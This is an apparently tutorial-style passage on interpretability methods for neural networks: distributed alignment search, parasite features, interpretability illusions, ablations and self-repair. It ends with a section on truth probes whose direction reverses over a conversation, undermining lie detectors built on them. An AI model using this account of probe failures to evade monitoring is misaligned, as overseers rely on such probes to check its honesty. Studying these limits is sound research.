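These are the original inputs in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees. The last step undoes the tilt, adds the two inputs and outputs 1 if the total is exactly 2.

Suppose a researcher assumes that y₁ stands for x₁. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, changing x₁ to 1 should change the output to 1. But copying y₁ from the source gives a total of 2.20, so the output stays at 0. If the researcher instead undoes the tilt, copies the first coordinate and then restores the tilt, the total is 2 and the output is 1.

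In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from 2023, learns it:

1. The researcher picks an algorithm, one of its variables and a layer of the network, and decides how many dimensions, k, to reserve for the variable.
2. A matrix R rotates the layer's states. At the start, R is random.
3. The network runs on a base input and a source input, which gives a base state h and a source state s. The researcher rotates both, replaces the first k numbers of Rh with those of Rs, and rotates the result back.
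4. The network continues from this edited state to an output.
5. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and notes its output.
6. Training adjusts R to make the network's output match the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The loss for each pair is

loss = −log(probability that the edited network gives to the algorithm's output)

After training on many pairs, the researcher tests R on new ones. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

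IIA = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's output / all swaps tested

If the outputs match after 920 of 1,000 swaps, the IIA is 92%.

A score of 50% can mean that the search found nothing. In the agreement task, half the swaps might be between two singular subjects or two plural ones. These swaps don't change the correct verb, so a network that solves the task would match the algorithm on them even if the swap had no effect.

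### Why an unrestricted map can fit anything

The rotation R in DAS is one kind of alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function of the state. A researcher could instead train a nonlinear neural network, as long as it has an exact inverse.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

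1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could put them in a list, even an infinite one. This is true of all finite strings of text.
2. Different inputs produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer there are states that lead to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
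5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network under some alignment map. This holds for all interchange interventions, including swaps that copy values from runs that other swaps have already changed.

Most of the assumptions are plausible for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove the second for transformers with random weights, assuming exact arithmetic. The third can fail when a model has a very large vocabulary and hidden states with few dimensions, because some tokens may then never have the highest probability, but in practice models seem able to produce every token.

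A strange but correct algorithm for subject-verb agreement shows why the theorem holds. It checks whether the subject and the nearest noun have the same number. If they do, it gives the verb the nearest noun's number; otherwise, it gives the verb the opposite number. We can make this algorithm fit any network that gets the verbs right.

The alignment map works like a lookup table. Each sentence has its own state, so the map can translate that state into a pair that records whether the nouns match and which sentence it is. "The keys to the cabinet" becomes (no match, sentence 1). An interchange intervention then changes this to (match, sentence 1).

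No actual sentence produces that combination, so the designer of the map can choose which network state it corresponds to. The algorithm outputs "is" here, because the nearest noun is singular and the nouns supposedly match. The designer therefore picks a state from which the network also outputs "is", which the third assumption guarantees exists. The proof repeats this step layer by layer, using the spare unit to carry the label forward. The network therefore passes every test, regardless of how it computes the verb.

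Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit in which the same thing happens on a small scale. It has two middle variables. D₁ is 1 if the first pair is equal, while D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four inputs in a single step. The output C is a copy of D₂, so D₁ has no effect on anything. But we can define new variables from these two:

B₁ = D₁

B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂, otherwise 0

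On every input, B₁ and B₂ have the same values as in the obvious algorithm for hierarchical equality. They also respond correctly to interventions. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), D₁ and D₂ are both 1, and setting D₁ to 0 leaves the output at 1. But setting B₁ to 0 while keeping B₂ at 1 requires D₁ and D₂ to be equal, so D₂ also becomes 0 and the output changes to 0, as it would in the algorithm. The translation has made a by-product look like a step in the computation, which no rotation of D₁ and D₂ could do.

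### Untrained networks that pass the test

Proving that a map exists does not show that anyone would find one in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran DAS with three kinds of map. One used the network's units unchanged, another used rotations, and the third used a reversible neural network.

Their first task was a version of hierarchical equality in which each object is a list of four numbers. They trained a three-layer network until it was almost always right and compared it with three algorithms. The first checks both pairs separately, the second checks only the left pair before computing the answer, and the third copies the first object and computes the answer in one step.

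The apparent location of the variables depended on the kind of map. With rotations, IIA for the two algorithms that check pairs was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. That result alone would suggest that the network works out the equalities early and has merged them by the third layer. With the reversible network as the map, however, IIA was close to perfect in every layer.

They then tried networks with random weights, which can't solve the task. With the most complex map, IIA for the algorithm that checks both pairs was over 80%.

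The second task was indirect object identification, which researchers often use to study language models. In a typical prompt, two friends named Juana and Kristi find a mango at a bar, and the text breaks off after "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable that records the order of the names. If A and B stand for the first and second names, the order is ABAB when A gives something to B, and ABBA when B gives something to A. The algorithm outputs B in the first case and A in the second.

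Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters had learned the task. But IIA was near-perfect for untrained models of every size when the map was a reversible network of eight layers. The two smallest models scored lower after full training than before it, possibly because their states had become too similar for the map to separate.

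These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained transformer has random weights, so it can't have learned how to find an indirect object, but its states still preserve the words of the prompt. Most likely, the map itself learned to work out the order of the names and to make edits that cause the random later layers to produce the right name, which would mean that the solution was in the map. Powerful probes raise the same problem, and Sutter and colleagues compare the two cases at length.

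The non-linear representation dilemma is the choice of how flexible the map between a network and an algorithm should be. Rotations may miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, while more flexible maps may match the network to an algorithm it doesn't implement. There is no agreed way to make this choice.

### Putnam, Searle and the rock

Philosophers had a similar debate decades earlier about what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if some mapping from physical states to computational states is enough, almost any object carries out almost any computation.

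Suppose a rock passes through the physical states r₁, r₂ and r₃ as it warms in the sun, and a simple machine goes from state A to state B and back to A. If we label r₁ and r₃ "A" and r₂ "B", the rock goes through the machine's states in the right order, but only because we chose the labels to make it match.

A common reply is that the mapping must also preserve the machine's causal relations, including what would happen if the object were in a different state. David Chalmers added in the 1990s that the machine's states should have several parts, each with its own counterpart in the object. The rock fails these requirements because the labels cover only what actually happened to it.

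The theorem shows that causal abstraction doesn't rule out trivial matches if the alignment map is unrestricted. This is so even though causal abstraction seems to supply the missing requirements: it divides the algorithm into variables, gives each variable a separate place in the translated network, and requires the network and the algorithm to match under interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than the older ones.

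### Replies to the triviality argument

One reply is that the theorem proves only that a map exists. Building it would require complete knowledge of the network and its states, and Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting. When they tested maps for indirect object identification on names that hadn't appeared in training, IIA was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard similarly note that even multi-layered reversible networks failed to learn some of the maps that the theorem guarantees exist.

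This is only partly reassuring. The reversible networks failed on the algorithm for hierarchical equality that copies the first object, where IIA stayed around 50%, but they succeeded on the other two and on indirect object identification. The maps also worked on test prompts that weren't in the training data, as long as the names in them were, so a standard test on held-out examples would not have exposed the problem.

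Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and ask what people want from an explanation. On the interventionist view of causation, explaining something largely means knowing what would change it. An alignment map that satisfies the commuting condition allows this kind of control, at least in principle, and lets a researcher change one variable without disturbing the others. Geiger et al. therefore accept that the network implements the algorithm, even when the map is very complicated.

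In the lookup-table example, though, the designer can produce "is" on demand only by already knowing which states lead to it. The map doesn't help anyone understand how the network gets from the subject to the verb.

Geiger, Harding and Icard answer that a true claim about implementation need not be a good explanation. People almost always want to know what a network will do on untried inputs or after more training, not just how it behaves on a fixed list of inputs, and most tasks have no complete list anyway. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who has learned hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child really compares the two relations, the same ability should work with arrows pointing up or down. If it doesn't, the child's internal state never represented "same" in general.

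On this view, researchers should decide which maps to allow by how well they generalize. A map that follows how the network stores information should still work on a new sentence, whereas a lookup table has no entry for it. There is some evidence for this, since variables that researchers located with linear maps have helped predict how language models behave on altered versions of a task.

It is hard to say how new the inputs have to be. The maps for the untrained Pythia models passed with new prompts but failed with new names. Felekis and colleagues offer one way to make the requirement precise, though their work concerns causal models in general rather than language models. They require the match to hold across a specified set of environments, which is stricter than testing a single environment and more practical than testing every possible one. Their method looks for the map with the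 smallest worst-case error across that set.

Many researchers use linear maps, including rotations. A rotation can't compute whether two names are in a certain order unless the state already contains the answer in a linear form. Later layers could also plausibly read whatever a linear map finds, which is the same advantage linear probes have. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter definition that allows only linear maps that never make a vector longer, which prevents a map from amplifying a weak signal.

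The experiments give this restriction some support. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the flexible map had near-perfect IIA throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The linear map's IIA rose roughly with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, though they can't justify the intuition formally. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that even linear maps can connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates a real variable.

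### Circles, onions and curves

The linear restriction would be a mistake if networks often stored information in other forms. The best-known possible example comes from Joshua Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Other researchers have found that models represent numbers along a helix.

A circle rules out the idea that each property has a single direction, but it lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. DAS can rotate the state until the plane lines up with two coordinates and then swap both. The swap copies an actual day from the source, so the result is always a point on the circle. For this reason, Geiger, Harding and Icard classify these features as linear and multidimensional.

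Steering is more likely to go wrong. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, a steering vector that moves the state in a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre, where there is no day. The halfway point is 0.22 of the radius from the centre.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports an effect like this in a language model that predicts numbers. When the model's predictions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, the internal states for different means lie along a curve. The experiment steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700 by adding the difference between the average states for those two means. When the mean reached 500, the predictions were far too spread out. Moving the state along the curve instead shifted the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100. This is good evidence against steering in straight lines, but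 it doesn't show that a linear swap would fail, because a large enough linear subspace can contain the whole curve.

Some recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single running state, learn a code that a rotation cannot separate into its variables. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and some of them developed what the researchers called an onion representation. Each symbol has a direction, and the size of the vector along that direction encodes the symbol's position in the sequence.

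A simplified version has two symbols with directions a and b, and sizes of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for the first, second and third positions. Then

ABA = 1.01a + 0.1b

AAB = 1.1a + 0.01b

Copying the second symbol of AAB into ABA should give AAA, encoded as 1.11a. But copying only the coefficient of a gives 1.1a + 0.1b, which doesn't encode any sequence, and copying both coefficients gives AAB. Each symbol's position is stored in the digits of its coefficient, and no linear subspace contains the second digit without the others. To read the code, a network has to find the largest part, subtract it and repeat the process on what remains.

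In this case DAS with rotations would find little, even though the network depends on the second symbol. We don't know how often large language models use such codes. Geiger, Harding and Icard, whose paper cites work from 2026, say that nobody has found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained language model. *Parasite Features*, from November 2026, lists studies from a growing literature on complex representations that may go beyond the linear hypothesis. The disagreement is partly about what "non-linear" means, since some of these studies concern circles and helices, which are curved but still fit inside linear subspaces.

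A low IIA with rotations is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a variable. *Parasite Features* recommends trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail, while checking carefully for false pathways. Based on the Pythia experiments, two such checks are to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and to test the map on names that weren't used to fit it.

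## When a successful intervention misleads

Swapping part of a model's state can produce the output that a hypothesis predicts even when the hypothesis is wrong about how the model computes it. The earlier toy model illustrates this. Its state (n, g) contains a noun's number and gender, but its output, 2n, depends only on number. A positive output means "are" and a negative output means "is".

Let the base be "brother", with state (−1, −1), and the source "sister", with state (−1, 1). Both are singular, so copying information from one to the other should not change the verb. But a researcher might swap the component along the direction (1, 1)/√2, which is −√2 in the base and 0 in the source. The swap adds (1, 1) to the base, so the new state is (0, 0). The output rises from −2 to 0, and the model gives "is" and "are" equal probability.

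With an invertible map that is not a rotation, the verb flips completely. Let z₁ = g and z₂ = n − g. The base becomes (−1, 0) and the source becomes (1, −2). Replacing the base's z₁ with the source's gives (1, 0), which maps back to n = z₁ + z₂ = 1 and g = 1. The output is then 2 and the verb is "are". Since z₁ is gender, the experiment seems to show that a feminine subject makes the verb plural.

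The cause is z₂. If n − g stays fixed while g rises by 2, n has to rise by 2 as well. *Parasite Features* gives the general form of such a swap for any invertible linear map:

new state = base + (r · (source − base)) w

The swap reads the difference between the two inputs along r and writes it along w. Here r is (0, 1) and w is (1, 1), so the swap reads gender and writes to both gender and number. In a rotation, r and w must be the same direction, which is why the first swap moved n only half as far.

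### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call results like this interpretability illusions. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The value h₃ carries the input to the output. They call h₁ causally disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0.

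With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, swapping the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h₃ gives the same output. A researcher who looked only at the output could conclude that the network carries x along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that combines a disconnected unit with a dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object identification task. In their example, Mary and John visit a shop, and the model should complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". According to an earlier analysis by Wang and colleagues, some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode in their output whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads, called name movers, use this information to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between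 the two groups but contributes little.

The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction for name position in the hidden units of this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured what percentage of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each swap removed. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the swap replaces | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
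|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden units, but the matrix applied to them produces only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden state have no effect on the layer's output. Removing the part of the MLP direction that lies in those dimensions eliminated most of the direction's effect. For the residual-stream direction, the researchers treated the part that doesn't affect the main name movers' queries as disconnected, and removing it made little difference. They also found an effective MLP direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the existence of such a direction is weak evidence about what the layer learned.

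### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the test that removes the disconnected part. In the small network, h₃ is the obvious correct answer, but its direction also has a disconnected part:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first vector on the right has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. A swap that uses only the second vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by this standard the correct direction would also count as an illusion.

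The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter than 1, and Wu and colleagues do not rescale it. They expect that rescaling it to length 1 would increase the loss, but rescaling returns the output to 5. The illusory direction also gives 5 when rescaled, and without rescaling it gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the correct direction's output. The test therefore fails to distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. Wu and colleagues are still right that a real representation can overlap with directions that later layers ignore, because nothing in training prevents it.

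They also interpret the GPT-2 result for the MLP direction as a failure to find anything, because swapping along it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same signal, so removing almost half the logit difference is a large effect for one component.

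A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues has a more serious weakness. In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that changed the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome", but they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. As Wu and colleagues point out, such a direction may only mean "give the source's answer". This criticism does not apply to the name experiment, whose test sentences had new names and templates.

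The remaining disagreement is about what normally happens in the MLP. It may contain two real signals about name position that cancel out, which the swap then separates. Makelov and colleagues admit they can't rule this out but consider it unlikely. Their argument predicts an effective direction in every MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all of these layers were involved in the task.

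### A part with more effect than the whole

Replacing the MLP's whole state did not shift the output toward the wrong name, so the 46.7% must come from splitting the state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state pushes the output in the opposite direction.

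In the toy model, swapping "brother" and "sister" along (1, 1)/√2 raises the output by 2. Swapping along the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 2, and swapping the whole state changes nothing:

2 + (−2) = 0

Such excesses are common. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median DAS score is two to three times the score for swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective. The usual loss keeps falling as the effect grows, even after the effect exceeds what changing the whole input would produce. When they trained DAS to match that total effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. With the usual loss, DAS even found effects at places inside the network where swapping the whole state had no significant effect.

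A direction that has a larger effect than the whole state is not necessarily illusory. The residual stream direction in GPT-2 also had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), and it passed the other checks. The comparison shows how much of the effect a researcher can safely attribute to the network, although two real signals that cancel would make the whole state look inactive.

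### States the model never produces

The swap along (1, 1)/√2 left the toy model in the state (0, 0), which no noun produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such states divergent in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They found that three common methods can produce them: adding a difference of averages, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS. Divergence is hard to avoid. For example, if a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

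Some divergence is harmless. If the next step multiplies the state h by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result. An unusually large value is also harmless if later layers use only its sign. But whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being made. A change that doesn't affect the final output may still mislead a researcher who wants to know what an individual weight does.

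In other cases, the edited state activates a route that natural states never use. Grant and colleagues construct a network with four inputs and three hidden units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the units is positive. The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates u₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates u₂. The natural states for B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate none of the units.

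To turn B into A, a researcher might add the difference between the two averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now answers "A", but only because unit u₃, which is 0 for every natural state, is now 0.5.

The same edit can have a side effect that appears only in some contexts. Suppose the network instead compares three scores and chooses A in a tie between A and B:

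A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B: 0.25

C: u₃ + c − 1

The number c comes from the context. When c is 0, the edited state gives A, since A and B both score 0.25 and C scores −0.5. When c is 0.9, the edited state gives C, which now scores 0.4. All the natural states still give A or B when c is 0.9, so only the edit has made the network sensitive to c.

Grant and colleagues propose an extra loss term that keeps edited states close to the average of natural states with the same variable values. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this term reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). They caution that the term does not rule out hidden routes.

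Another limit is that a search for unnatural states would not reveal that the conclusion about gender is false in the toy model. Swapping z₁ turned "brother" into (1, 1), which is the ordinary state for "sisters", and the model then did what it always does with a plural noun.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* gives a general account of such cases. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property, and a steering direction changes the output. A parasite feature arises when an alignment map connects the two but the model does not. In the toy model, g is the discriminative direction and n is the steering direction.

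The illusions Makelov and colleagues describe are a special case, in which the discriminative direction is disconnected and the steering direction is dormant. A parasite feature requires neither condition. For example, a map could combine gender and number into a parasite feature even if the model used gender to choose between "she" and "he" and number to choose the form of every verb.

The main theorem concerns a property with two values and an output with two sides, such as singular and plural verbs. It has three conditions:

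1. Along the discriminative direction, every input with the property has a reading above some threshold D, and every other input has a reading below −D.
2. Along the steering direction, a reading above some threshold S puts the output on one side, and a reading below −S puts it on the other.
3. The two directions are not parallel, and gap / spread > (max + S) / 2D.

Here "gap" is the smallest distance between any natural state and a steering threshold, and "max" is the largest reading, positive or negative, along the steering direction. "Spread" is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs with the same value of the property.

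The last condition ensures that a suitable amplification exists. Two inputs with different values differ by more than 2D, and the map has to amplify this difference enough to push any state to the other side, a distance of up to max + S. The map also amplifies small differences between inputs with the same value, and the amplified differences must stay smaller than the gap so that they don't change the output. If all three conditions hold, some invertible linear map passes the interchange test, whether or not the model connects the two directions.

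A rotation can't amplify anything, so it needs more favourable conditions. The difference in the property must be large compared with the readings along the steering direction (D > max + S), and the states within each group must vary little. If the toy model stored gender as ±3 instead of ±1, "brother" would be (−1, −3) and "sister" (−1, 3). Giving "brother" the reading of "sister" along (1, 1)/√2 would then move it to (2, 0), and the verb would flip without any amplification.

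The theorem alone does not establish that a particular feature is a parasite, because that also requires evidence that the model handles the two directions independently. Independence is difficult to define, but *Parasite Features* suggests two signs of it: the properties are unrelated in the training data, or moving along the discriminative direction does not shift the boundary between outputs.

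### Subject gender and verb number

The first experiment used Pythia-1b, which handles ordinary agreement well, and a rule that no competent model should follow. Under this rule, a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, so "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". All the subjects were singular.

The researchers trained two kinds of alignment map on the state at the subject. One was a rotation. The other added an invertible linear map on only two of the rotated coordinates, so it was barely more flexible. With the second kind, swapping "gender" strongly controlled the verb's number in many layers, most of all in layer 4. Rotation alone had a weaker effect.

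Rotations were not always safer. In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation scored 2.53 and the best map of the second kind scored 2.46. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best rotation scored 2.03 and the best map of the second kind scored 2.83. These scores are on a logarithmic scale, where 2.5 means that the swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 12.

Another test used sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The second kind of map made the topic (food or entertainment) control whether Llama-3.1-8B called the sentiment positive or negative. On new sentences, the swap increased the likelihood of the intended label relative to the other by a factor of 37.

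### The carried one

Nobody would seriously propose these rules, so finding them does little harm. A parasite feature is more dangerous when it matches a plausible hypothesis. For two-digit addition, a natural hypothesis is that the model adds the ones digits, records whether to carry a one, and includes the carry when it adds the tens digits. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry, while 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If this hypothesis is right, copying the carry variable from the second problem to the first should change the model's answer from 91 to 81.

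Llama-3.1-8B solves over 99% of these addition problems, but earlier work on the interpretability benchmark MIB could not locate the carry variable with rotations. A slightly more flexible map located it at layer 20, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. This success alone does not show that the model stores the carry in a form that rotations miss.

The researchers removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found to check whether the model needed it. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed random two-dimensional subspaces instead, accuracy averaged 99.12% over ten trials, with a variation of 0.13 points. The subspace may do a little more than a random one, but a model that relied on it for carrying should have made many more mistakes.

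A more telling result, because it doesn't depend on an ablation, came from changing the task. The researchers trained maps to make the same carry signal add or subtract n, for every n from 1 to 9, and each map worked in at least 96.6% of cases. Carrying a one shouldn't change a sum by 3, so these features are clearly parasitic. Successfully changing the sum by 10 is therefore poor evidence that the model carries in the proposed way. The model might still compute a carry somewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form.

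### Intervention landscapes

*Parasite Features* also introduces a way to see the problem. The flexible map acts on two coordinates, which form a plane. For each of many points across this plane, the researchers moved a randomly chosen test prompt there, let the model continue, and recorded how the output changed.

For the carry variable, problems with and without a carry formed two separate groups along one diagonal. Both groups lay in an area where the output stayed the same, so moving a problem from one group's position to the other's would leave its sum unchanged. The areas where the sum rose or fell by 10 lay on either side, along the other diagonal. The swap worked because it copied one coordinate and kept the other, which moved the state out of both groups.

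The toy model behaves the same way. Copying both z₁ and z₂ from "sister" to "brother" leaves the verb singular, but copying only z₁ makes it plural.

As a control, the researchers made the same plot for ordinary subject-verb number agreement at layer 2. Singular and plural subjects lay in the areas that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively, so the direction that separated the subjects could also be used to change the verb. The perpendicular pattern is therefore not just a product of the plotting method. But this is a single control, and parasite features do not have to be perpendicular, so a plot with a less clear pattern would be hard to interpret.

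### Components that only look unnecessary

*Parasite Features* acknowledges another possible explanation for the small loss of accuracy after removing the carry subspace, which is that language models can sometimes compensate for damage, an effect known as self-repair. As Makelov and colleagues recount, Thomas McGrath and colleagues showed in 2023 that ablating one component can activate later components that are normally inactive. For indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues identified "backup name movers", heads that behave somewhat like the main name movers.

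To give the toy model a backup, we can add a second copy of the noun's number, m, and let the model use it only when the first is missing:

output = 2n + 2b, where b = m if n = 0, and b = 0 otherwise

For "sisters", n and m are both 1 and the output is 2. Setting n to 0 switches on the backup, so the output stays at 2. Setting only m to 0 also leaves the output at 2. Ablating each copy separately therefore suggests that the model uses neither, but ablating both brings the output to 0. An interchange intervention avoids this mistake. Replacing n with −1, its value for a singular noun, changes the output to −2, because the backup stays off unless n is 0.

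Interchange interventions can also miss redundancy. If a model stores several copies of the subject's number and writes "are" whenever at least one is plural, changing a single copy to singular doesn't change the output. The researcher then has to edit several components together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty components form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

Other components matter only in combination. Wu and colleagues looked for name position in the attention heads of GPT-2's layer 8. When they left out one head at a time, IIA fell most for heads 6 and 10. But a direction in any single head gave an IIA of 0%, and using heads 6 and 10 together gave less than 20%. A researcher who tested only single heads would have concluded that none of them carries information about name position.

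### Testing necessity and sufficiency together

An interchange intervention tests sufficiency, meaning whether changing a part of the model is enough to change the output as predicted. An ablation tests necessity, meaning whether the model can still do the task without that part. Parasite features produce false positives in interchange interventions, and backups produce false negatives in ablations, so the two results have to be interpreted together.

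| Swap gives the predicted output | Ablation harms the task | Explanations to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the pattern as proposed, or the subspace also contains something else that the model uses. |
| Yes | No | The pattern is a parasite feature, or a backup replaces it. |
| No | Yes | The pattern is one piece of a larger code, or the ablation damaged something else. |
| No | No | The model doesn't use the pattern, or it has redundant copies. |

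The carry variable belongs in the second row. A researcher can decide between that row's two explanations by looking for components that become active after the ablation and removing them as well. Tests like the one with ±n also help, because they don't involve an ablation.

A feature can pass both the swap and ablation tests even if the model doesn't use it. In the original toy model, swapping z₁ makes the verb plural, and ablating the plane of z₁ and z₂ removes n, so the model can no longer choose a verb. Both results fit the false claim that the model uses gender to choose the verb. A better test ablates gender (g), which the swap reads, separately from number (n), which the swap changes. Removing g has no effect on the verb, while removing n does, so the model can't be using gender. The carry variable was easier to rule out because Llama hardly needed any of the subspace for addition.

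Ablations can also create divergent states. Setting n to 0 produces a value that no noun has, so some of the resulting damage may come from the unnatural state rather than from the missing information. Replacing n with its average doesn't help if half the nouns are plural, because the average is also 0.

Finally, both tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) note in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that testing every input is often impractical, so researchers estimate IIA from a random sample. If c were near 0 throughout that sample, the edit to Grant and colleagues' network would turn B into A every time, and the results would not show the switch to C at 0.9.

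## Stability across inputs and conversations

A representation is stable if a pattern keeps the same content and role in the model's computation across a stated range of inputs. A claim of stability has to specify the range because no experiment can cover all possible text.

### Three things that can stay fixed

A claim of stability can be about the direction that carries a property, about what a reading along that direction correlates with, or about what happens when someone changes it. Suppose a model's state has two numbers, (x, y), and let n be 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. In ordinary text the state is (n, 0), and the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" is

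output = 2x + 2y

This equals 2n, so the verb is correct. Now suppose the prompt starts with an instruction to use the wrong form of every verb, and the model obeys. The output has to become −2n, which could happen in several ways:

| What changes | State | Output | Reading of x for a plural subject | Effect of raising x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary text) | (n, 0) | 2x + 2y | 1 | Favours "are" |
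| Later layers reverse their use of x | (n, 0) | −2x + 2y | 1 | Favours "is" |
| x changes sign | (−n, 0) | 2x + 2y | −1 | Favours "are" |
| Number moves from x to y | (0, −n) | 2x + 2y | 0 | Favours "are" |

The last three rows produce the same verbs, so we can't tell from the model's answers which one is right. A probe trained on x in ordinary text would still work if the later layers changed, would be wrong about every sentence if x changed sign, and would read 0 everywhere if number moved to y. A steering vector along x would have the opposite of its intended effect only if the later layers changed.

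The row with the changed later layers also shows that a stable representation can affect the output in different ways. A model that represents the subject as plural but has to use the wrong verb should write "is". The test is whether changing the representation has the right effect given the rest of the computation.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to read a sequence of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. They then edited the model's internal representation of one written state, leaving the text unchanged. When the edit should have changed the next state, the model followed the edited value 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they kept the edit but changed the next move, the prediction usually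 changed to match, because the edit still represented the same state.

### Factuality over a conversation

A lie detector built on a truth probe would need to work throughout a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a direction separating true from false answers can reverse within a few turns. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and proceeded as follows:

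1. They collected yes/no questions and balanced them so that "yes" was correct as often as "no". Otherwise a probe could do well just by detecting the word "yes".
2. They gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" already filled in as its answer and once with "No", and recorded the state at that word. This let them examine answers that the model would not have given itself.
3. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear probe, to predict from the state whether the answer was correct. The training questions were generic ones, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space.
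4. They summarized the result on other questions with a margin score:

margin = sum over all questions of (probe's score for the correct answer − probe's score for the wrong answer)

If the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2 on the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin, or −5 if the scores are swapped. A negative total means the probe tends to rate wrong answers as more factual than correct ones.

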